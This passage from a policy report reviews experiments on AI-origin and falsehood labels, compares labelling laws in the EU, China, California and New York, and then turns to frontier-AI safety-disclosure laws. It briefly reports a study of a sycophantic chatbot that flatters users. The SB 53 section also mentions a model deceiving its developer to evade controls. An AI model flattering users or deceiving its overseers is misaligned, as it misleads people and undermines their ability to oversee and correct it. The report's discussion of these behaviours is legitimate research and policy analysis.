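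The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no measurable difference. Support changed by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and by 1.04 points less than with the human label. Both differences could be due to chance. The AI label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

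People noticed the label, since 94.6% of those shown it believed that AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those shown no label.

The experiment does not rule out a small effect. The confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 1.73 of the 9.74 points, or about 18% of the persuasion. Older participants were an exception, as text labelled as AI-written persuaded them 3.13 points less than text labelled as human-written.

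The label's wording may have made the messages more persuasive, since "expert AI model" is more flattering than the labels most platforms use. The researchers had also corrected any factual errors, and readers persuaded by a sound argument have not been deceived, so the result is little evidence of how labels affect false content. It is more worrying for accurate but one-sided messages, because if a small group flooded social media with them, labels would probably not make them much less persuasive.

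Wang and colleagues found something similar with their article on basic income. The label lowered readers' confidence in the article's accuracy but did not lower their support for the policy, so readers can doubt a source and still find its arguments convincing.

Conversations with chatbots show a similar gap between what people think of an AI system and how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI did not significantly change how people saw it, probably because they already knew. Banners that warned about sycophancy made people see it as less objective but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

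### Belief in true and false posts

In Altay and Gilardi's first study, the AI label reduced belief in both true and false headlines. But in an experiment in China, an AI label made true posts less credible and false posts more credible.

In spring 2024, 433 people there each rated eight short posts on food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were true and four were false. The survey software randomly added a red line to some of them, warning that a detector had identified the content as AI-generated. On a five-point scale, the line lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.209 points. The regression also gives a coefficient of −0.922, which appears to be the difference between the label's effects on true and false posts. If so, the effect on false posts was:

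0.922 − 0.209 ≈ 0.71 points higher

That is about 18% of the scale's range, compared with a 5% loss for true posts.

The researchers suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which makes false posts that sound factual seem more authoritative. People also associate machines with coldness and a lack of human expertise, which counts against true posts meant to explain something. Participants with more negative attitudes to AI did penalise true posts more. But this explanation only works if readers applied one stereotype to the false posts and the other to the true ones, and they did not know for certain which posts were true.

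The choice of posts offers a simpler explanation. In a pretest, the researchers kept true posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so the false posts started near the bottom of the scale and the true ones nearer the top. If the red line merely made people less sure of their own judgement, both sets of ratings would move towards the middle, and the label would seem to make false posts more credible and true ones less so.

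The selection also left out convincing falsehoods, for which labels are most needed. With only four false posts, one or two unusual ones could have affected the result considerably. Attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in many Western countries, so even a sound result might not hold elsewhere.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested labels on images with 1,354 participants from the United States and the EU. They judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, with six true and six false claims in each half. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw labels on every AI image, and a third group saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. The table compares the control group with the other two combined.

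| Claim and image | Belief in the claim when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| **False, AI-generated image** | Lower |
| **True, AI-generated image** | Lower |
| **False, human-made image** | Higher |
| **True, human-made image** | No clear change |

People seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. Labels helped slightly with false claims that had AI images, raising the chance that people correctly rejected one from 82.1% to 84.9%.

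To see whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones overall, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0, however trusting or suspicious they are. The average score was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups with labels. At the participants' average level of caution, a score of 0.47 corresponds to believing roughly 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and a score of 0.41 corresponds to roughly 40% and 25%.

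The decline is tiny and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it is weak evidence that labels made people worse at this task, but much stronger evidence that labels did not noticeably help. Participants still liked the labels, and 75.7% wanted to see them on real platforms.

The experiment's design may have made labels look less useful than they are. The researchers could not find enough true claims with AI-generated images on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. If realistic AI images mostly accompany false claims on social media, treating a label as a warning would work better there than in the experiment. The instructions also asked participants to identify false claims, which may have encouraged them to use labels as clues.

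### The implied truth effect

Labels can change how people judge unlabeled content, as Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed with fact-checking warnings in *The Implied Truth Effect*. When some false headlines carry a warning, readers may assume that fact-checkers have approved the headlines without one.

That assumption can be reasonable. Suppose half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine 40% of them, make no mistakes, and put a warning on every false one they find. True headlines never get a warning, and 60% of false ones escape. The chance that a headline without a warning is true is then:

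0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%

A reader who knew all this should raise their estimate from 50% to 62.5%, but they would also extend that extra trust to every false headline the fact-checkers had missed.

In the first of two studies, 5,271 American participants each rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of those six headlines by 0.032 and raised that of untagged headlines by 0.011. The increase was similar for true and false headlines.

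The second study asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing headlines, and used a much bolder warning, the word "FALSE" stamped across the picture. When no headlines were stamped, people said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped, people would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines.

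Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy by stamping "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines as well. People could then infer that a headline with no stamp had not been checked. Willingness to share unstamped false headlines fell to 26.9%, slightly below the level when no headlines were stamped.

Whether warnings do more good than harm therefore depends on how much false content gets one. They reduce average belief in false content only when:

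share labelled > gain for unlabelled items / (gain for unlabelled items + loss for labelled items)

The threshold is about 26% based on the first study's figures and about 32% based on the second's. Both estimates are rough, because the gain would probably shrink if readers knew that fact-checkers examine very little. Participants in the second study had read that 75% of the headlines had been checked.

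An AI label could have a similar side effect if people take unlabelled content to be human-made, or even true. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*). Each saw 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and judged whether the events shown had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label.

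Labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations). The increase was clear only for authentic photographs, at 0.024, and believing those more is an improvement. Greater belief in unlabelled AI images would be harmful, but the experiment was too small to show whether labels caused it. The increase for those images was 0.011, which could be due to chance.

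Even if unlabelled fakes gained the full 0.019, the threshold would be about 17%, lower than for fact-checking warnings. Actual coverage may be below that, since Resemble AI found almost no disclosures on the AI-flagged Meta advertisements it checked.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same side effect in two much larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total. Labelling only some posts made unlabelled images seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share political news posts with AI images, even when the claims were true.

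Altay and Gilardi, by contrast, found no change in how people rated unlabelled headlines, perhaps because headlines are text rather than pictures. A photograph is some evidence that an event happened, so learning that an image is probably not AI-generated is more informative than learning that a person wrote a headline, since people have always written false headlines.

### Labels of origin and labels of harm

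Labels can disclose that content came from AI or warn that it is false or misleading. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading.

In the first experiment (October 2023), the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, but the gap between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance.

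The labels differed more in their effect on sharing. "AI-generated" lowered people's stated willingness to share the post by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The four labels tested lowered it by 0.15 on average, so the other three must have averaged about 0.19. People share posts for reasons besides believing them, and may find an AI-generated picture of a celebrity just as entertaining once they know what it is. "False" could deter people more because sharing a post labeled false is embarrassing.

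The second experiment, two months later, combined the approaches in a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people. This label reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest effect of any label, but neither statement strengthened the other's effect. Effects on sharing were generally smaller than in the first experiment. The evidence that warnings reduce belief is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduce sharing.

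Because every image was both AI-generated and misleading, any fall in belief counted as a success. The experiments could not show whether the "AI-generated" label would also have reduced belief in a true claim with an AI illustration, as it did in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Participants also took the AI label as a sign of whether the content was true. They reported that every label, including "AI-generated", had helped them at least somewhat to make that judgment.

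Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between the two approaches. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief that the events had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and "Misleading" lowered it by 0.28. The comparison was imperfect because the text under "Misleading" also stated that AI had generated the media.

The gap was much wider for text. In Altay and Gilardi's first study, a "false" label lowered ratings of headlines about three and a half times as much as an AI label did. This fits the idea that origin matters more for pictures than for text. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv that a former French ambassador shared in March 2026. People who learn that AI generated such a video lose most of their reason to believe it, but if they learn that AI wrote an article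 about the same attack, they still don't know whether the attack took place.

In a 2026 evidence review by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, labels modestly reduced the credibility of AI-generated misinformation on average. The review pooled 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. The effects varied so much with the type of content, the design and the context that the panel advises against relying on labels alone.

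Telling people in advance how AI systems produce content and that these systems make errors worked more consistently. It reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, according to Valenzuela and Herasimenka. That figure does not show whether true content also lost credibility. Wang and colleagues' briefing seemed to make participants warier of an unlabelled article as well, so a general reminder about AI may be more likely to make readers doubtful than to help them tell true content from false.

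The review also found that people have become more sceptical of fake images, while more recent studies report higher credibility for AI-generated text. Labels of origin therefore seem to be weakest for text, where readers increasingly need protection.

The two kinds of label also require different knowledge. A newsroom knows whether it used AI, and an image generator can mark its own output, so origin labels can go on millions of items without anyone checking their claims. Somebody has to investigate a claim before warning that it is false, and by then many people may have seen it. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked email from 2017 indicating that Facebook took more than three days to apply its "disputed" tag. Origin labels are a tempting substitute for warnings because they are easier to apply, but they also mark accurate AI-assisted journalism and don't cover lies that people wrote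 without AI.

The two kinds of label therefore need different tests. A warning of falsehood works if it reduces people's belief in false claims without reducing their belief in true ones. A label of origin, such as "AI translated this article from German", works if readers understand how the content was made, even if they trust it as much as before.

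## Content-labelling laws compared with the evidence

The labels required by law mostly disclose where content came from, so a fair test is whether readers correctly understand how it was made. The laws differ in whom they bind, whether they cover text, and whether review by an editor removes the duty to label.

### The EU's rules

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets separate duties for providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. A newspaper that drafts articles with ChatGPT is a deployer, and it is also a provider if it builds its own chatbot for readers.

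Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that could pass for real. They must also disclose AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret public interest broadly. An AI summary of an article about a town council's decision counts, and so does a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease. Fantasy novels do not count. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user does not count either, because nobody has published it. The rule on text therefore does not cover AI assistants' answers, even though they often contain errors.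 The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

Text is exempt from the visible label if it meets two conditions. A human must have reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company must hold editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects reviewers to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar, having an editorial policy or using a second AI system to check the text is not enough. The publisher should also make the responsible person or company easy to identify and contact.

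Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a local newspaper with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

Two more rules took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. One bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The other requires providers whose systems were on the market before August to mark their output so that software can detect it. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), describes the four-month grace period these providers received as a last-minute compromise. Neither rule changed the visible labels that publishers must use.

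Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted. Bechmann, De Gregorio and Botan (2026) led the work on its labelling section. Signing is voluntary, but non-signatories must still obey the law. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories, 219 of them for the labelling section. The news publishers among them are mostly Greek and Lithuanian, such as Alter Ego Media and Delfi. Other publishers may see little to gain from signing, since the code lets media companies use their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exemption.

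### Marks that only software can see

Machine-readable marks, unlike visible labels, are meant for software rather than readers. In the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explain why providers need at least two kinds of mark. The first is signed metadata, a record attached to a file that shows whether AI generated or altered it. Metadata is easy to read but easy to remove. The second is a watermark embedded in the content itself, which should survive if the metadata is removed.

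Text is the hardest content to mark. Words on a web page have no file to carry metadata, so copying them loses any record of their origin. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice, which can be detected only if the passage is long enough. The final code treats text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, as often too short to watermark reliably. An editor who rewrites a draft can also weaken the pattern.

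The exemption for edited text removes the newspaper's duty to add a visible label, but the AI provider must still mark what its system generates. A reader with detection software might therefore find AI text in an article that lawfully has no label. This discovery can reduce trust more than disclosure would, and readers may not care that the newspaper followed the law. A publisher that relies on the exemption should consider how it would explain its use of AI if asked.

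### China, California and New York

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on several kinds of AI output, including text, and hidden labels in file metadata. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check for it. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if the metadata confirms this, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform itself has found traces of AI. The measures have no exemption like the EU's for text that an editor has checked.

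California's AI Transparency Act applies mainly to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment delayed the act's start from January to 2 August 2026 and set duties on large platforms to begin in 2027 and those on camera makers in 2028. The act does not cover text, so it would not require a label on any of the articles used in the news experiments.

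Digiday's *The ad industry has an AI label problem* reports that New York requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated humans from June 2026. State legislators introduced a separate bill for news, the NY FAIR News Act, in early 2026. As introduced, it would require news that generative AI had substantially composed to carry a disclaimer and be reviewed by a human before publication. Under the EU's rules, human review can replace the label, whereas the New York bill would require both.

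### Three articles about one council vote

Suppose a town council votes to close a library, and a newspaper covers the vote in one of three ways.

In the first case, a reporter writes the story, an AI tool corrects the grammar and tightens some sentences, and an editor checks the result. In the second, a model drafts the story from the minutes and a reporter's notes, and an editor checks the facts and can reject the piece. In the third, software turns the minutes into an article and publishes it without anyone reading it.

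Under the EU's rules, only the third needs a label, provided that the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for the other two. But the order of the work can matter more than how much AI wrote, because the Commission treats the exemption as void if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. A story that a reporter wrote almost entirely would therefore need a label if AI reworked it after approval, while one that AI drafted entirely would not if the editor approved the final version.

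| Article on the council vote | EU label | Label under the New York bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-edited, then checked** | No | Probably not |
| **AI-edited, then reworked by AI after approval** | Yes | Depends on how much AI rewrote |
| **AI-drafted, then reviewed** | No | Yes |
| **Fully automated** | Yes | Yes, and it would also need human review |

Whether the EU requires a label also depends on the topic. An automated report of an amateur football match may not be a matter of public interest, and if it isn't, the report would not need a label even if nobody had checked it.

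Newsrooms will also face less obvious cases. For example, an editor with forty automated summaries to approve in a morning may read each one but check few of the facts. The legal scholar Krisztina Rozgonyi, in the Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026), expects normal professional editing to qualify, but the article calls the threshold vague. Rozgonyi also thinks smaller outlets may now have to put their editorial policies in writing.

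### What the label is for

Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) argue in *Understanding AI transparency* that a label's design should depend on its purpose. The article, based on research they compiled for the EU's AI Office, distinguishes three purposes.

If the aim is transparency, a simple disclosure can be enough, as long as people notice it and it does not mislead them about how much AI did. To judge content, people need to know more, such as whether AI generated or edited the text, what sources it used and what editorial standards applied. To have more control over what they see, they need a way to act on the information, such as a filter for AI-generated content.

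EU bodies have described the purpose of the rules differently. The European Commission's web page summarising the rules, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, says disclosure is expected to help people "calibrate their trust" and avoid misinformation. The code of practice has the narrower aim of telling people about AI's role, and says labels are not meant to show whether content is trustworthy.

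The evidence supports labelling much better as a way to tell people that AI made something than as a way to counter misinformation. Experiments have found little sign that labels make content less persuasive or help people tell true claims from false ones. Labelling laws will therefore probably not reduce belief in misinformation, even if every publisher complies.

None of these laws gives readers a right to filter out AI content, although machine-readable marking could make filters possible. A browser could hide marked images for people who do not want to see them, without changing what other readers see. That would suit readers with strong objections better than a label they have to look for on every page.

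### One label or several

The first draft of the code (December 2025) would have required signatories to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. The second category was very broad, covering the use of AI to rewrite or summarise a human's text and to remove background noise if this made an interviewee seem to be somewhere else. The drafters later made any part of the first draft voluntary if they thought it went beyond the law.

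The final code requires only an icon or label with the letters "AI" as its main element. It encourages signatories to also say whether AI generated or modified the content, and to describe the changes in a second layer that readers can open. When the drafters tested designs in several EU countries, versions with a clear text label such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity.

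The experiments on wording support that addition, because credibility held up better when the label or its definition made clear that AI had not done everything. Helberger and colleagues likewise warn that a generic label can lead people to assume AI wrote everything. The two letters the code requires are therefore its least informative part.

The exemption makes the bare label less misleading. Since EU law requires a label on text only when nobody has properly reviewed it or taken responsibility for it, readers who see "AI" above a news story and assume that no editor checked it will often be right. But if a newspaper voluntarily adds the same label to an article that an editor did check, readers may think nobody checked it, and the newspaper will lose trust for being more open than the law requires. A sentence such as "AI drafted this report from the council's minutes, and our local editor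 checked it" would avoid the confusion.

The words "generated" and "modified" describe what AI did to a story, but not what a person did. An AI-generated story may have had an hour of fact-checking or none. For news, that difference matters more than whether the software wrote all the sentences or only half of them.

More categories would also mean more disputes about where an article belongs. If a reporter writes an outline, has a model turn it into prose and then replaces a third of the sentences, two honest editors could classify the article differently. A short description of how the article was made is easier to get right than a five-step scale, though it is harder for software to read and for a regulator to compare across outlets.

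The code rightly requires a basic label that readers can see without doing anything. Only the extra information, which many people will miss, can be hidden until the reader clicks.

The code's advice on placement is less certain to work. For text, it suggests putting the label near the headline or elsewhere at the start, because the law requires disclosure by the time people first see the content. But labels on sponsored articles worked better further down the page. Publishers could put the label at the start and repeat it further down, and they should check whether readers remember it.

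### Labelling by origin or by risk of deception

Advertisers have instead tried labelling AI content mainly when it could mislead people. According to Digiday, the trade body IAB published a framework in January 2026 that treats artificial humans as the clearest case for a label. Under the framework, advertisers should also label AI depictions of dead people, digital copies of living people in invented events, and images and videos made from a prompt. They don't need to label altered backgrounds, improved audio or routine post-production.

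The World Federation of Advertisers makes a similar distinction. Its policy director for AI, Gabrielle Robitaille, argues that an advertisement needs a label when AI materially shapes what people believe about the product. By that test, AI-generated hair supposedly washed with a shampoo would surely need a label, while an AI-generated beach behind the bottle would not.

Labels that say content was made with AI lower belief in accurate content as well as false content. Limiting them to cases where AI could deceive avoids casting doubt on harmless uses, and keeps labels rare enough that people might still pay attention to them. Under this approach, a newspaper would label an invented photograph of a flood but not a carefully translated article.

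The weakness of this rule is that the advertiser decides whether a picture is misleading. A company that expects a label to reduce clicks has a strong reason to conclude that its own picture misleads nobody. Viewers may also take the absence of a label as a sign that a picture is real. Someone other than the advertiser needs to be able to check that decision.

The IAB addresses this by requiring metadata with every advertisement, using a technical standard called C2PA, so that platforms can see what AI did and add a label if they disagree with the advertiser's decision not to. This is the framework's best idea because it separates the record, which should be complete, from the message to the public, which can be selective. It still depends on advertisers filling in the record honestly and on software not deleting it.

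The EU's rules take into account the risk of deception as well as whether AI produced the content. They define a deepfake as something that would falsely appear authentic. For text, they use the absence of human review as a rough guide to risk. This is sensible because readers can learn little from an article's wording about whether anyone checked the facts, and outsiders can judge whether a review took place more easily than whether a text "could mislead".

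Even risk-based laws usually require a label that mentions only AI, although Wittenberg and colleagues found a larger effect when the label also warned that the image could mislead people. Advertisers won't volunteer that wording, so lawmakers who want the effect of a warning will need somebody independent to investigate the claim and issue one.

### When honest publishers lose trust

A voluntary rule puts honest publishers at a disadvantage, because they lose trust by disclosing their use of AI, while a rival that conceals it loses trust only if exposed. Compulsory disclosure removes much of this disadvantage but not the loss of trust, which appeared in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even when disclosure was mandatory. If everyone obeys the rule, all newspapers face the same loss of trust, and readers who dislike automation cannot switch to a rival that conceals it. A fine also increases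 what a publisher loses if caught concealing AI use. These benefits depend on enforcement, because a compulsory rule that dishonest publishers ignore is as unfair to honest ones as a voluntary rule.

If a label reduces readers' trust, the EU's exemption gives publishers a reason to employ editors, since checking articles is another way to avoid that loss. This incentive could be the law's most useful effect on news, given how often Russell and colleagues found hallucinated claims in AI-flagged articles. The label experiments could not have detected any resulting improvement in accuracy, because they kept the text the same. To measure it, researchers would have to compare error rates in automated articles before and after August 2026.

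The same incentive could also encourage newspapers to claim reviews that never happened. The code does not require companies to document the review of each article, and media companies can rely on their existing procedures. If a regulator found a watermark in an unlabelled story, the editor could insist on having checked it. An invented quotation would suggest otherwise, but only weakly, because edited journalism contains mistakes too. A brief record of who checked what would make the exemption much easier to enforce. It would also create paperwork for newsrooms and a risk that officials use the records to pry into editorial decisions. That risk is presumably why the code also includes a commitment to protect editorial independence and journalists' sources.

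The exemption also poorly serves readers, who want to know whether and how a human reviewed AI-assisted work. Under the EU's rules, an article that passed such a review can appear with no mention of AI or the editor, so readers miss the information most likely to reassure them. Publishers can choose to include it, but readers may then trust them somewhat less than if they had said nothing.

### Missing and mistaken labels

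No labelling law will cover everything. The AI Act does not apply to people using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and a platform does not become a deployer under it merely by hosting other people's content. People running disinformation campaigns will not label their content just because the law requires it. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, lists marking deceptive images, audio and video as one way very large platforms can reduce risks, but that provision does not cover text.

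The EU's exemption deliberately leaves further gaps in labelling. An unlabelled article could be written by a person, drafted by AI and then reviewed, on a topic the rules don't cover, or missing a label the law requires. Readers who assume that "no label" means "no AI" will often be wrong. The evidence about implied truth suggests that this mistake matters more for images than for headlines.

Mistaken labels are a separate danger, and it grows when platforms rely on detection software. Suppose that a platform checks 1,000 articles, of which 100 are AI-generated. Its detector catches 90 of those but also flags 2% of the 900 human-written ones, which is 18. One label in six is then wrong:

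18 / (90 + 18) ≈ 17%

If only 20 of the 1,000 articles were AI-generated, the same detector would catch 18 and wrongly flag about 20 human-written articles, so more than half of the labels would be wrong. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.08%, the figure Russell and colleagues cite for theirs, would mislabel fewer than one human-written article in 1,000.

A reporter whose work is wrongly labelled as AI-written has good reason to complain, because the label can harm human writing as much as AI text. The code encourages companies to let outsiders report missing or incorrect labels, and requires them to review substantiated reports and correct any breach without undue delay. A correction may still come too late for news, since most people read a story soon after it appears.

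China's three levels of certainty are one response to imperfect detection. "Suspected" is more accurate than "AI-generated" when a platform relies on a detector. But readers may not notice the difference, and a reporter accused of suspected AI use has no easy way to disprove it. An experiment could test whether readers notice by showing them the same post with each of the three labels and asking how sure they are that AI made it.

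Relying on publishers' own declarations has the opposite effect, producing few false labels but many missing ones. For newspapers, missing labels are probably preferable to false ones. A newsroom knows how it produced an article, and a regulator can use detection software to decide which unlabelled articles to ask about without showing its suspicions to readers.

### The right to know

The tests so far have judged labels by their effects, an approach many supporters of labelling would reject. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, describes the core idea as a right to know that a machine made content that could pass for real. On this view, people are entitled to a label even if it doesn't improve their judgement, just as a vegetarian is entitled to know that a sweet contains gelatine even if it tastes the same and does no harm.

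This argument is a good reply to some of the evidence. A vegetarian can use a food label whether or not labels lead the average shopper to buy fewer sweets, and a reader who objects to automated journalism has a similar interest in knowing whether an article was automated. A publisher can't defeat the argument by pointing to lost trust. If readers trust a newspaper less because they now understand how it works, their earlier trust depended on their not knowing. That trust was valuable, but the publisher was not entitled to keep it by staying silent.

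However, the right to know does not justify every label, because it is a right to accurate information. If the label "AI" makes readers think nobody checked an article that an editor spent an hour correcting, it misinforms them, and the publisher can fairly complain about the trust it loses as a result. The right to know is therefore a reason to prefer a sentence describing who did what, even if a bare "AI" label would be easier to enforce.

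Disclosure also needs a limit. Newspapers have always used agency copy, press releases and uncredited rewriting, and few readers expect to be told that an article was spell-checked. A reasonable limit is to disclose what would matter to a substantial number of readers. That clearly includes using AI to draft an article but probably not using it to correct commas, though many readers in the Trusting News survey set a stricter standard.

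The hardest case for the EU's law is the second council story, which AI drafted and an editor checked. If people have a right to know that a machine wrote what they are reading, the editor's check does not remove that right, just as a health inspection does not remove the right to know that food contains gelatine. The law's exemption for such stories makes more sense if the right is to have somebody answer for the text. That can reasonably satisfy readers who mainly want accurate news, but not those who think news organisations should never use AI, because they cannot tell which articles to avoid. New York's bill would serve those readers better, but it would reduce trust in newsrooms that check their work carefully.

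## Safety disclosures by AI developers: what carries over and what does not

A safety disclosure is information that a developer publishes or reports about its models' risks, safeguards and incidents. Unlike labelling laws, which cover what AI produces, safety-disclosure laws cover what happens inside the few companies that build the most powerful models. Supporters of these safety laws hope developers will behave better because others are watching.

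### What developers must disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, set the pattern. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. With each new model, large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

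The duty to report "critical safety incidents" is narrower than it sounds. Three of the four kinds require actual harm. If thieves copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

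New York's RAISE Act borrows much of its language from California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois adds audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
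| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Yearly independent audit** | No | No | Yes |

Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the Illinois audits as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary auditing expertise.

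New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. The EU can fine the same company about 3% of its revenue for breaking the EU's labelling rules, so an unlabelled deepfake could cost it far more than an unreported safety incident.

The public will see only part of this information. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and all three states let developers confidentially submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. New York will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents from 2028, and Illinois from 2029.

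### Different readers and a different purpose

Participants in the label experiments were ordinary people who judged a text or picture, often with little besides the label to go on. Regulators, evaluators, business customers and journalists read safety disclosures as part of their jobs. They can compare this year's report with last year's, ask the developer questions and consult specialists. The label experiments do not show how these readers would react.

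Most other people will hear about a safety report second-hand, perhaps through a headline about a model that could help hackers. They are closer to the readers in the experiments, although the headline is about the danger of a product rather than who wrote a text.

The two kinds of disclosure also need different tests of success. A label has to inform the people who see it, but a safety-disclosure law could succeed even if the public never read the frameworks, provided that having to publish test results made developers test their models more carefully. A fall in trust is not necessarily bad either, because readers who learn that a model has dangerous abilities and weak safeguards should trust its developer less.

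California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that public trust in AI "would significantly benefit" from access to information about what the most advanced models can do. The disclosure penalty gives some reason to doubt this, but it appears that no published experiment has tested how people react to developers' safety reports. Any prediction about those reactions therefore relies on analogy with other kinds of disclosure.

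### Restaurant hygiene grades

In a much-cited case from 1998, Los Angeles County introduced restaurant window cards showing the grade from the latest hygiene inspection, with an A for 90 points or more out of 100. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores went up after the cards were introduced. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%, more than customers switching to cleaner restaurants could explain, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had improved their hygiene.

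Later work does not support crediting the grade cards with the 20% fall in illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards were introduced, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They found the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading. The higher inspection scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, because inspectors may become more generous when one point decides a restaurant's letter grade.

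Even if the restaurant grade cards did work, they had features that safety disclosures lack. An inspector graded every restaurant on the same scale, and a diner who saw a C could eat somewhere else. Under SB 53, the developer chooses its own risk thresholds, assesses its own model and writes the summary. The Illinois auditors will be independent, but they will check whether a developer meets the law's requirements for its framework, not how dangerous its models are, so a developer could pass with a poor framework if it followed it faithfully.

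There is still a good argument for these laws that does not depend on the restaurant study. In *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything*, a review of research on mandatory disclosure, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) concluded that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive the information but a significant effect, good or bad, on those who provide it. Evidence from several fields supports this pattern, but applying it to AI developers is an analogy, because nobody has yet compared developers' conduct with and without a disclosure law.

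### Disclosing when rivals stay silent

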